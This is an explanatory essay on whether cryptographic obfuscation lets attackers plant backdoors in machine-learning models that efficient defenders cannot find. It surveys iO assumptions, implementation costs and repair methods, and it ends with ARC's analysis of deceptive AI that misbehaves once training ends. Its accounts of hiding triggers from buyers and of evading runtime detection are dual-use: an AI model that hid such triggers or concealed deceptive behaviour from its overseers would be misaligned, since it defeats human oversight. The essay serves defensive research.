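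The LWE assumption of Jain, Lin and Sahai concerns unstructured lattices. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on these and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. Other results in the same papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, so this work makes plain LWE look somewhat safer.

The obfuscator of Cini and colleagues may be more exposed because it uses NTRU. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists an NTRU-based signature standard among the systems whose security analysis the attack could affect. Whether the attack applies to the obfuscator depends on the obfuscator's polynomials and parameters, and on whether its proof needs NTRU to be sub-exponentially hard.

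A better quantum attack on unstructured lattices remains possible. In August 2026 Daniel Simon published a proposed efficient quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Such an algorithm would threaten lattice cryptography much more broadly. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that Simon's algorithm doesn't work, but Saarinen describes whether any such algorithm exists as "genuinely open".

LPN is a problem about decoding random error-correcting codes. Through AI-assisted experiments, Saarinen found an attack on some versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme that also uses codes. The attack recovered the secret keys of several public challenges within minutes on a laptop. But it works by finding a hidden algebraic structure that McEliece codes have and random codes lack, so there is no apparent way to use it to solve LPN.

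OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 bears more directly on one of iO's assumptions. The hypothesis was that satisfiability for formulas with three variables per clause takes truly exponential time. Finding the seed of a local generator has the same form, since each output bit puts a condition on a few seed bits. The new algorithm can therefore search for the seed in less than exponential time.

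This doesn't contradict the local-generator assumption, which allows some sub-exponential attacks, such as the method of guessing 500 bits. An attack would refute the assumption only if the exponent of its running time grew more slowly than every fixed power of n. The result also has no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

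Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers at each company had independently found flaws in cryptographic systems used on the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. They don't affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies have not named the affected systems.

The pairing assumption deserves the most attention here. Practical pairings use elliptic curves, and the companies urge a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which would replace elliptic curves and systems such as RSA. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, reports that the Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on one common elliptic curve in March 2027. That is consistent with a weakness in elliptic curves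 but does not establish one. A fast classical algorithm for discrete logarithms on every elliptic curve would break the decision linear assumption on practical pairings, but a flaw in RSA or in one particular curve would not necessarily do so.

None of the disclosed results breaks any of the 2021 assumptions against classical attackers. AI could also make failed attacks more informative, if laboratories publish them. CIRG asks laboratories to share which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A serious but failed attempt to break random opening or equivocal LWE would be better evidence for that assumption than any it has now.

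### What follows if an assumption fails

If P equals NP, iO exists, because the alphabetical search becomes efficient. But polynomial-size circuits also become learnable, so the majority vote defends them. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not imply P = NP.

Proving that iO is impossible would be hard because iO exists if P = NP, so such a proof would also show that P differs from NP. Researchers are more likely to break individual candidates than to prove that every possible obfuscator fails.

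The other assumption in the backdoor theorems, that one-way functions exist, adds less than it seems to. Komargodski, Moran and colleagues proved in 2014 that iO gives one-way functions unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve NP problems, at least for infinitely many input lengths. Let Z be a circuit that always returns 0, and let O(Z; r) be its obfuscation with random choices r. If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient algorithm could usually find suitable choices r from the obfuscated circuit. To test whether a logical formula has a solution, write it as a circuit of the same size as Z, obfuscate it and run that algorithm:

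- If the formula has no solution, its circuit is equivalent to Z. The obfuscations of the two look alike, so the algorithm finds an r for which O(Z; r) is exactly the circuit it received.
- If the formula has a solution, no such r exists, because O(Z; r) returns 0 on every input and the circuit it received does not.

Checking r therefore solves the satisfiability problem. Someone who believes in iO only has to add that NP is hard in the worst case.

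The remaining failures affect iO and the backdoor results differently. The table assumes that the argument from private puncturable PRFs is sound.

| What fails | Consequence for iO | Can efficient defenders still lose at runtime? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings or LPN | no proof from the 2021 assumptions or their later versions | yes, if the lattice assumptions hold |
| LWE | pairings, LPN and local generators still give iO | yes, through iO |
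| Every iO candidate | no evidence that iO exists | yes, if the lattice assumptions hold |
| Pairings and LWE | no proof from well-studied assumptions | unknown |

The first two rows rely on different mathematics, so the claim that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable is better supported than iO. A large quantum computer would break the assumptions about pairings, but no known quantum algorithm would break those about unstructured lattices. Kalavasis and colleagues' proof that a dishonest firm can hide a backdoor in any suitable trained network depends on iO, and nothing replaces it if iO fails. Lattice problems would still allow backdoors in networks with certain random layers.

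## Could an obfuscated language model be built today?

Nobody can build one today. The backdoor theorems require only that an obfuscator run in polynomial time, which can still be far too long in practice. *Obfuscation* (2026), a survey by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, puts the running time of the most conservative schemes above λ^10, where λ is the number of bits of security. At λ = 100, λ^10 is 10^20 operations, and doubling λ multiplies that by 1,024.

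Much of this overhead comes from the last stage of the construction, which turns functional encryption into iO. For each input bit, the user's computer must run the encryption algorithm inside a decryption and use the result in the next round.

Early implementers had to simplify the obfuscators they built. Halevi, Halevi and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding*, implemented an obfuscator for branching programs, which read one input bit at each step. To make it run at all, they dropped the protection against users who give a bit one value at one step and a different value later, so their code is limited to programs that read each bit only once.

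### Diamond iO

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces the repeated encryption with matrix products. The obfuscated program contains a starting vector and two matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1. To run the program on the input 01, the user multiplies the vector by the first bit's 0 matrix and then by the second bit's 1 matrix. With 64 input bits, 128 matrices cover all 2^64 inputs. The product encodes the input and an encrypted copy of the hidden program. The user computes on this encoding, and a final published matrix unmasks the result only if the user ran the intended computation.

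Each encoding hides its contents with a secret vector and a public matrix. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, Suegami explains why the secret has to change with the input. If the inputs 00 and 01 shared both the secret and the public matrix, subtracting one encoding from the other would cancel the public matrix and expose the secret. Using a separate public matrix for every input would make the program exponentially long. Diamond iO keeps one public matrix and multiplies the secret by a different random matrix for each bit value, so every input gets its own secret.

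The security proof needs two assumptions besides LWE. The first, private-coin evasive LWE, concerns the published matrices and has known counterexamples in some forms. Roughly, it means that a short matrix K with BK = P helps an attacker only to turn noisy samples for B into noisy samples for P. The second, all-product LWE, is the new assumption that the samples look random even though all the secrets are products of the same few matrices. For 64 input bits, 128 matrices generate about 1.8 × 10^19 secrets. Suegami derived part of this assumption from ordinary LWE, but the derivation fails for the encodings of complete inputs because they share one public matrix, while LWE would supply a fresh one for each secret. For general circuits, the proof also relies on the pseudorandom oracle model, the idealised setting that Branco and colleagues use.

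In a June 2026 revision, Suegami and colleagues estimate that their matrix products run at least 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) times faster than the stage they replace. But the products now take less than 10^-31 percent of the obfuscated program's total running time. Almost all the time goes into decrypting the functional encryption, a step their construction still requires.

That percentage implies that the whole evaluation would take more than 10^33 operations, even if the matrix products took only one. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need about 30 million years. Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) calls Diamond iO's running time "planetary" rather than "galactic", and suggests that a few more optimisations might make it usable for some purposes. Buterin's target is a day on a powerful graphics processor, or about 10^20 operations, so those optimisations would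 have to reduce the total by at least another 13 orders of magnitude.

### What has run so far

Machina iO, the Ethereum Foundation team behind Diamond iO, has run some code. According to the Zero Knowledge podcast's newsletter *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte program. If the circuit has a one-bit output, a table of its outputs for all 16 inputs fits in two bytes, and that table would already be a perfect obfuscation.

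These figures probably understate the resources a complete system would need. Suegami's 2025 implementation included the matrix products in full, but those take relatively little computation. The implementation could perform only linear operations on the encrypted data, hid a short key instead of a whole circuit, and left out the hashing step that general iO requires. Suegami warned that its parameters might provide less security than assumed.

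The team's next target was 64 input bits. A table for 64 bits would fill more than two billion gigabytes, so an obfuscator that reached this length would do something a table cannot. *Machina iO*, a roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that includes the team, scheduled a complete 64-bit obfuscation for the third quarter of 2026. Under another version of the roadmap, the team could also meet the goal by publishing an estimate of the hardware costs.

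It is unclear whether the team met either goal. In late August 2026, PSE's blog listed two posts on iO, and neither title mentioned a 64-bit result. That month, Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) still described Diamond iO as requiring too much computation to run.

### The size of a language model

A prompt of 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, is 1,600 bits long if the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, because each token takes 16 bits. That is 400 times the input length of the 4-bit circuit and 25 times the 64-bit target.

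The number of gates is a bigger problem. Suppose the model has 100 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and uses 8-bit numbers. To predict the next token, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token of the prompt. An 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders of five gates each and 8 half adders of two gates each, for a total of 320. Adding the product to a 32-bit running total takes another 160 gates. (These counts treat exclusive-or as a single gate.) The model therefore needs about

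100 × 10^8 × 480 ≈ 5 × 10^12 gates.

A circuit with fewer than 40 gates can compute any function from four bits to one bit, so the model is 11 orders of magnitude larger.

The conservative schemes also require more computation as the prompt gets longer. Their security proofs have a step for every possible input, which means 2^1600 steps for this prompt. To leave 100 bits of security overall, each step must have about 1,700 bits, so λ is about 1,700 and λ^10 is about 2 × 10^32. Running the plain model takes about 5 × 10^12 gate operations. Obfuscation would therefore multiply the computation by more than 10^19, before accounting for the size of the model. A developer could choose a smaller λ, but the proof would then no longer guarantee security.

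Diamond iO would also need enormous storage. In the 2025 design, each matrix has to carry every bit of the encrypted program, so its number of entries grows with the square of the program's length. The small model's weights take up 8 × 10^8 bits, so each of the 3,200 matrices would have at least 6 × 10^17 entries, or about 80 petabytes at one bit per entry. Developers could shrink the matrices by encrypting the weights with an ordinary cipher and putting only the key in the matrices. But the user's computer would then have to decrypt the weights inside the obfuscated computation, which is already the slow part.

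All these figures are for a single token. For a 500-token answer, the user would have to run the program 500 times.

*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* similarly argues that using cryptography to contain a powerful AI would have too much overhead to be feasible, even after plausible breakthroughs in hardware. Better algorithms are harder to rule out, since Diamond iO made one stage of obfuscation 35 orders of magnitude more efficient without new hardware. Buterin compares iO with SNARKs, short proofs that a computation was done correctly, which were also impractical in 2010 and have since become usable. The estimates here show that nobody can obfuscate a language model now, but they are weak evidence about whether it will become possible in the next decade.

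An attacker could avoid most of the computation by obfuscating only the hidden test that recognises triggers. In the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues, the test for language models reads a 128-bit seed, only twice the 64-bit target. But the rest of the program would stay readable, so a buyer could find the wire that switches to the malicious model and fix it at 0 without learning which inputs set it to 1.

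### A cheaper method without a proof

Local mixing, the subject of Buterin's third survey, avoids the algebra of LWE and pairings. It first rewrites the circuit with reversible gates. The gate in Buterin's example acts on three wires and flips the first if the second carries a 1 or the third carries a 0. Applying the gate twice restores the original values. Buterin's circuit for adding two 2-bit numbers grows from 8 ordinary gates to 16 reversible ones on 14 wires. The obfuscator then adds junk gates, shuffles the circuit and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with others that do the same thing.

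Reversible gates make this mixing easier because they don't destroy information. An AND gate, by contrast, gives the same output on 00, 01 and 10, so a long random chain of such gates tends to end in only a few possible outputs. However, a reversible circuit needs extra wires that start at fixed values, and a user who sets them differently may learn how the program works, so the obfuscator adds gates to prevent this.

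The security of local mixing does not reduce to a standard hard problem. Buterin compares it with the design of ciphers and hash functions, which researchers came to trust after decades of attacks and repairs. Local mixing's designers hope to use AI to compress that process into a few years. Buterin calls this a "wild and risky bet" and notes that many earlier attempts to hide keys inside readable code failed. If local mixing became practical for large circuits, an attacker could use it to hide a backdoor, but only until someone found a way to undo the mixing.

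### Would a buyer accept an obfuscated model?

Even if obfuscation took little compute, a buyer such as a bank could still recognise an obfuscated model by its unusual structure and refuse all such models without determining which ones had backdoors.

Kalavasis and colleagues reply that honest firms may also obfuscate their models to keep them secret. If many did so, a bank that refused obfuscated models would miss out on good products. Firms do want secrecy, but most have easier ways to get it. A firm that wants to keep its weights secret can run the model on its own servers and sell access. Its customers then have only black-box access, and Goldwasser and colleagues' signature check hides a backdoor from them without obfuscation. A firm that publishes its weights usually wants others to study or adapt them, which obfuscation would prevent.

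Obfuscation makes the most sense when a customer must run the model itself, perhaps because its loan files are confidential, but the supplier won't reveal the weights. Today they could use secure hardware that runs the model without showing it to the customer. Zero Knowledge reports that Machina iO hopes to eventually replace the trust such hardware requires. So if iO became practical, some honest suppliers might well adopt it.

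Kalavasis and colleagues' comparison with Microsoft Office is weaker. Microsoft has to compile its source code to make Office run fast, and compiling also hides the source. Obfuscating a model would slow it down without benefiting the customer. It would not stop piracy either because, as Buterin points out, an obfuscated program can still be copied. A customer could pass on a working copy of the model without understanding its weights.

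Buyers who refuse obfuscated models therefore give up almost nothing at present. They would give up a lot only if iO became efficient enough for honest suppliers to use widely. But refusing these models does not protect against backdoors in networks that look ordinary, such as those that Goldwasser and colleagues hide in the random numbers used for training.

### Opacity without cryptography

Ordinary trained networks are also hard to read, although training adjusts their weights to improve the model's answers, not to resist analysis. No theorem shows that efficient algorithms cannot find the backdoors in such networks, but no known method is guaranteed to find them all.

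People also obfuscate ordinary software by rearranging the code, for instance to stop players from modifying a game. Buterin likens this to the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet, and notes that such obfuscation regularly gets broken. A trained network may be harder to analyse than rearranged code, but its obscurity has no better theoretical support.

This kind of opacity has practical advantages for an attacker today. It requires no extra resources, the model runs at normal speed, and it has no unusual structure that a buyer might object to. But a backdoor that relies on this opacity may become visible as soon as someone develops a better method for analysing networks.

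## What would let a defender win?

Christiano and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem for a defender who has only the finished model and one suspect input. Many defenders have more information, such as developers who have the training history of a model they trained. A bank that only wants sound decisions can also try to correct a model's answers without first deciding whether the model has a backdoor.

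### Knowing how the model was made

In the obfuscation attack, a defender who holds the unpunctured key can recognise the trigger at once. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the training process and the dataset might do the same for a developer who fears that training has produced a deceptive model. ARC proposes four variants of the game to explore such ideas:

- The defender sees the attacker's computational trace, a record of the steps the attacker took.
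- The attacker has a limited computing budget.
- The original function f has to come from training on a dataset.
- The attacker chooses the trigger, which must satisfy a formal condition that is expensive to check.

ARC proves no theorems about these variants, but some consequences follow from results that already exist.

Giving the defender a full trace of the attacker's work would make the game too easy. The attacker chooses f before f∗, so the trace contains f, and the defender can run f on the suspect input and compare the outputs. Real training leaves no such copy. If a model became deceptive during training, a cooperative version of it may never have existed. The developer would have the data, the random seeds and many sets of intermediate weights, but would still have to work out what they imply about one input. A more realistic game would show the defender how the delivered function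 was produced without revealing f, but ARC does not specify how to define such a game.

Who keeps the training record also matters. The random-feature attack of 2022 tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that a proof of correct training is not enough unless the client also certifies the randomness. A client such as a bank could do this by supplying the random numbers itself. A developer that trains its own model has an advantage because it keeps the logs and generates the seeds.

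Limiting the attacker to polynomial time doesn't help the defender, because the obfuscation attack already runs in polynomial time. Even a tight polynomial limit fails in theory. Suppose obfuscating a circuit with n input bits takes n^10 steps and the attacker may use only about n². The attacker can choose an input distribution in which all but the first n^(1/5) bits are 0, and obfuscate a circuit that reads only those bits, which takes (n^(1/5))^10 = n² steps. The trigger's probability rises to 2^-(n^(1/5)), but this still falls below every inverse polynomial as n grows, so efficient defenders still lose.

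The limit does help at realistic sizes. With n = 100,000, the attacker in this example could use a key of only ten bits, and a defender can try all 1,024 possible keys.

**Learning f from data.** This variant rules out the pseudorandom function used in the impossibility proof, because no efficient algorithm can learn such a function from examples. It must also fix the training algorithm. Otherwise, a "training" program could ignore its data and output an obfuscated pseudorandom function. With an honest algorithm and clean data, the defender can train a second model and compare its answer with the suspect model's, though this requires a full training run. If two training runs agree on 99% of inputs, the second model correctly predicts f's value at a random trigger about 99% of the time.

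If the attacker can alter part of the dataset, the variant becomes the well-studied problem of data poisoning. Kaneko argues that a defender can relearn a trigger rule installed through poisoned labels, and this also applies to the preference data used to fine-tune language models. The argument does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key, since those inputs no longer come from the distribution on which the backdoor has to work. An attacker can also make it hard to collect the labelled triggers that the defender needs to relearn the rule.

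Christiano and colleagues analyse a related relaxation in which f is drawn at random from a fixed distribution instead of being chosen by an adversary. Randomness alone doesn't help the defender, because the obfuscation attack already picks its f at random. But their analysis gives a useful test for the defender that draws a random function h close to the one it holds, which is to measure how often such draws disagree with its function on ordinary inputs. Suppose the probability of drawing h falls like exp(−1000t), where t is the fraction of inputs on which h disagrees, and ε is one in a million. If the measured disagreement is 1%, the defender mispredicts f's value at the given input only about 1% of the time, whichever f the attacker chose. However, no efficient method of making these draws is known for general circuits.

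**A condition on the trigger.** This variant is closest to deceptive alignment, in which a system misbehaves when it finds evidence that training has ended. A defender with unlimited time could check each input and reject those that satisfied the condition, provided ordinary inputs rarely did. An efficient defender would not have time for this check, so it would have to find the part of the model that responds to the condition. ARC gives no result on whether it can.

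### Averaging over nearby inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper also contains a defence that replaces the model's answer at each input with an average of its answers at nearby inputs. A parameter σ sets how widely those nearby inputs are spread. Two inputs much closer together than σ have almost the same neighbours, so they get almost the same average.

If a model scores applicants from 0 to 1 on salary alone, a defender can average its scores over all salaries within $10,000 of the stated one. A trigger that changes the salary by $196 moves this $20,000 window by $196, so the average changes by at most 196/20,000, or about 0.01. This bound holds for every model, including a backdoored one, because it depends only on how much the windows before and after the change overlap. The defender can estimate the average from a constant number of queries.

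The model stays accurate only if the correct answers change smoothly between nearby inputs and the inputs themselves are spread out smoothly. If the bank has a strict cutoff at $50,000, averaging blurs it. A larger σ stops larger triggers but blurs more, and the bank can measure the loss of accuracy on labelled applications.

The defence gives no guarantee against a trigger that moves the input much further than σ, and an attacker who knows σ can aim for one. There is also little evidence on how well this smoothing works against the 2022 attacks in practice. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implemented one of the attacks but left testing smoothing against it to future work.

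A second weakness appears when the attacker wants to harm or favour a particular person. *Oblivious Defense* gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The supplier could add a secret blacklist, so that the model flags certain people whatever they file. The supplier can defeat smoothing by also corrupting the model's answers for all returns similar to each victim's, which makes the average as wrong as the original answer.

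An accuracy test would not reveal this. Suppose a return has 64 fields, with values spread evenly over their ranges, and the supplier corrupts every return whose value in each field is within a tenth of that field's range of the victim's value. These returns make up at most 0.2^64 of the total, or about 2 × 10^-45.

### Asking the model about distant inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem in *Oblivious Defense* by querying the model far from the suspect input. Their method comes from a 1980s idea called random self-reducibility, in which the answer to one question follows from the answers to several random ones. They compare the method to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

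Suppose the correct answers are close to a linear function of n numbers, and the inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region. To find the answer at x∗, the defender picks two random points on a line through x∗, queries the model at both, and extends the line through the two answers back to x∗. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median.

The defender has to choose points that are each individually uniform over the region. Then, even if the attacker knows x∗, a model that is wrong on only 1% of inputs will give a wrong answer somewhere in a pair at most 2% of the time. The more obvious method, adding the model's answers at u and x∗ − u, fails because the attacker's choice of x∗ affects where x∗ − u falls, which may even be outside the region.

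The method magnifies small errors. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1 centred on x∗, a random point lies within distance 1/2 with probability only 2^-100. Almost all points lie near the edge, so the two query points tend to be close together and far from x∗. If they are at distances 0.98 and 0.99, with answers y₁ and y₂, the prediction at x∗ is

99y₁ − 98y₂.

An error of 0.001 in y₁ therefore becomes an error of 0.099. In general, errors grow in proportion to n. But the defender needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas fitting a new linear model takes at least on the order of n examples.

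The attacker can still steer the answer within the remaining margin of error. Goldwasser and colleagues remove any systematic bias by comparing the model with some correctly labelled examples, provided the noise in those labels is benign. This version also reduces error growth from order n to order n^0.9.

For polynomials of degree d, the defender queries d + 1 points on the line and fits a polynomial in one variable. Errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, and some growth of the form n^(cd), for a constant c > 0, is unavoidable. For example, on the unit ball in 10,000 dimensions, the polynomial (1 − |x|²)², where |x| is the distance from the centre, equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.0001 on all but a fraction e^-50 of the ball. A model that always returns 0 is therefore almost perfectly accurate whether the true function is this polynomial or zero, so the defender can't tell from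 its answers whether the correct value at the centre is 1 or 0.

The third result is the Goldreich–Levin defence described earlier, which works for Fourier-heavy Boolean functions. Any Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities, and it is τ-heavy if every non-zero weight has absolute value at least τ. If the suspect model is accurate enough, the search for important parities almost always returns the same list however the attacker built the model, so the attacker has essentially no influence over the repaired model.

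The accuracy requirement can be severe. Decision trees of depth log₂ n are 2/n-heavy. For n = 1,024, the theorem for yes-or-no labels requires the tree and the suspect model each to have an error rate of at most about one in 38 million against the true labels. When this holds, the repair runs in polynomial time, while the standard method for learning such trees from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps.

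### Why repair fails for a pseudorandom function

Both kinds of repair infer the right answer at one input from the answers at others. The original function in the impossibility proof is pseudorandom, so its other values give an efficient defender no usable information about its value at the trigger. The average over neighbouring inputs is close to 1/2, and the values at points on a line through the trigger are no more informative. The function also can't have a heavy Fourier coefficient. If it did, an efficient algorithm could find the corresponding parity and use it to distinguish the function from a random one.

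Goldwasser and colleagues prove a version of this limit for black-box defenders. If the true function has no structure, a repair method that uses k labelled examples and q queries to the model is no better than learning from about 2(k + q) labelled examples. The defender then gains nothing from access to the suspect model. They cite the theorem of Christiano and colleagues as a similar result for white-box access. The defences that Goldwasser and colleagues propose work because they assume structure in the true labels, which the attacker does not control. In ARC's game, the attacker chooses f and can choose one without that structure.

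### Checking an explanation instead of finding one

Even when obfuscation prevents an efficient defender from finding certain facts about a circuit, the defender may still be able to check those facts if someone supplies them. In the backdoor game, an honest supplier could give the defender the key K and the random choices that the obfuscator made. The defender would rerun the obfuscator with them and compare the result, gate by gate, with the circuit it received. If the two matched, the circuit would compute C_K on every input. A dishonest supplier could get f∗ through this check only if some other key gave exactly the same function as f∗, which a suitable pseudorandom function rules out.

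Every known method of finding the key and the random choices from the circuit alone takes exponential time. A buyer who is given them can check them by running the obfuscator once. But sharing them would undo the obfuscation, so a firm that obfuscated its model to keep it secret would refuse.

ARC hopes that something similar holds much more widely. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from a suggestion by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. To make this precise, it uses reversible circuits, in which every gate maps different inputs to different outputs. For a reversible circuit C that maps 3n bits to 3n bits, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture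 states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

A random circuit is extremely unlikely to have property P by chance. For n = 10, there are 2^20 inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the probability that none does is roughly e^-1024, or 10^-445. A circuit that flips every bit obviously has the property, because it turns the zeros at the end of the input into ones. The conjecture implies that checkable advice exists for every circuit with the property, including deliberately obfuscated ones.

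### Why the verifier's job is easier

A verifier that had to be right about every circuit would need a proof of P(C). ARC shows that this would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every logical formula without a solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false.

The link comes from turning a circuit C on n bits into a reversible circuit C′ on three n-bit strings x, y and z. C′ leaves all three strings unchanged if C(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0. Then C′ has property P exactly when C never outputs 1. (A footnote in the post states this backwards.) Proving P for every circuit that has it therefore requires proving, for every circuit that never outputs 1, that it never does.

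The conjecture only requires V to reject most random circuits, so its advice can be a good reason to expect P without being a proof. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n. On average, one eligible input to the scrambled part would produce an output ending in n zeros, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have P, and may accept the others too.

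This makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful against an attacker. The 99% guarantee covers only random circuits, so an attacker could build a circuit that lacks property P but still has advice that V accepts. The conjecture also doesn't provide a way to find the advice.

The conjecture is unproven, and ARC expects that, if true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an additional assumption, a slightly weaker form implies much stronger ones. A forum version of ARC's post, *a computational no coincidence principle*, dates the conjecture to 2023 and says ARC had not worked on it directly for a while, though its research plans partly depend on it. ARC might change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false for a substantive reason.

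### Building the explanation during training

More recent work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to produce the advice during the model's training. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes a "matching sampling principle". The conjecture is that every network architecture has an estimator that predicts the network's average output from its weights and an explanation no longer than a constant times the weights. Given the time it takes to run the network on N random inputs, the estimator should be about as accurate as averaging those N outputs. To prevent the explanation from just listing the answer, the full statement requires accurate averages across many randomly chosen contexts.

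The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator may not assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. Suppose the explanation predicts an average output of 0, and the estimator runs the network on 100 of the 2^n inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would count only the ones it had found and answer 100/2^n, unless the explanation gave it a reason to expect more.

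Understanding a network's structure could make rare failures much easier to measure. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with probability one in a million, its probability is 10^-18. A tester would need about 10^18 random inputs to see it happen once, but a tester who knew about the three events could estimate their separate probabilities with about 3 million inputs.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to get around obfuscation by explaining a model while it trains. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, argues that if someone could adversarially obfuscate a model's weights, standard mechanistic analysis of the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm runs alongside training and builds the explanation as the weights change, so it could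 record each piece of structure as it forms. Its running time must be at most a constant times that of training.

Even if true, the principle would not be enough to defeat the attack in the impossibility theorem. An estimator that only matches random sampling can miss a trigger that a random input activates with probability 2^-256, because sampling would miss it too. ARC expects its estimators to do much better than sampling on trained networks by using the networks' structure, but hasn't shown this in general.

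Researchers have made some progress on untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a method that estimates the expected output of wide, randomly initialised layered networks significantly better than random sampling does. The method starts with an approximate description of the input distribution and works out how each layer changes it, without running the network on any particular input. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), supports the result with theory and experiments.

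Trained networks are much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, includes one with 432 parameters, and ARC would regard matching sampling on it as a major research breakthrough. According to the 2026 overview, ARC does not yet fully understand how to identify a network's structure and turn it into useful advice in even one non-trivial case. Current language models have billions of parameters, so this approach is a long way from protecting their users.

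### What ARC infers about deceptive AI systems

In ARC's analogy, training takes the place of the attacker. The original function f stands for a model that cooperates everywhere, f∗ for a deceptive one, and the trigger for an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. ARC treats training as an adversary because there may be few safe assumptions about what training produces, but it does not claim that training really is one.

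ARC doubts that an unlimited defender's majority vote would work on a real deceptive model, because the trigger would not be random and the newly trained voters could be deceptive too. The vote also requires ε to be small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, but that condition should hold. If a deceptive model often differed from a cooperative one on the training distribution, training would probably correct it. Other methods that favour "normal" functions could also fail, because they might favour general-purpose planning.

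The random trigger is therefore the weak point of the analogy, but it weakens the positive results much more than the impossibility theorem. An attacker who can choose the trigger can still pick it at random, so having the choice cannot help an efficient defender.

ARC considers the theorem's exact backdoor unlikely to arise in training, but takes the looser kind of obfuscation discussed earlier more seriously. It concludes that detecting deception at runtime may be infeasible in the worst case for a defender who has only the finished model, and that information about training might make detection feasible. The theorem supports the first claim. The second is a hope based on the role of the key in one construction, and no theorem yet shows that a realistic training record would be enough.

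Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences like the depth check for decision trees. A deceptive model would need a mechanism for recognising that training was over. That mechanism would be active on the trigger and inactive on most ordinary inputs, so a defender might be able to detect it even if the trigger were not random. ARC calls the general idea mechanistic anomaly detection. According to the 2026 overview, nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it tries to explain why trained models perform well.
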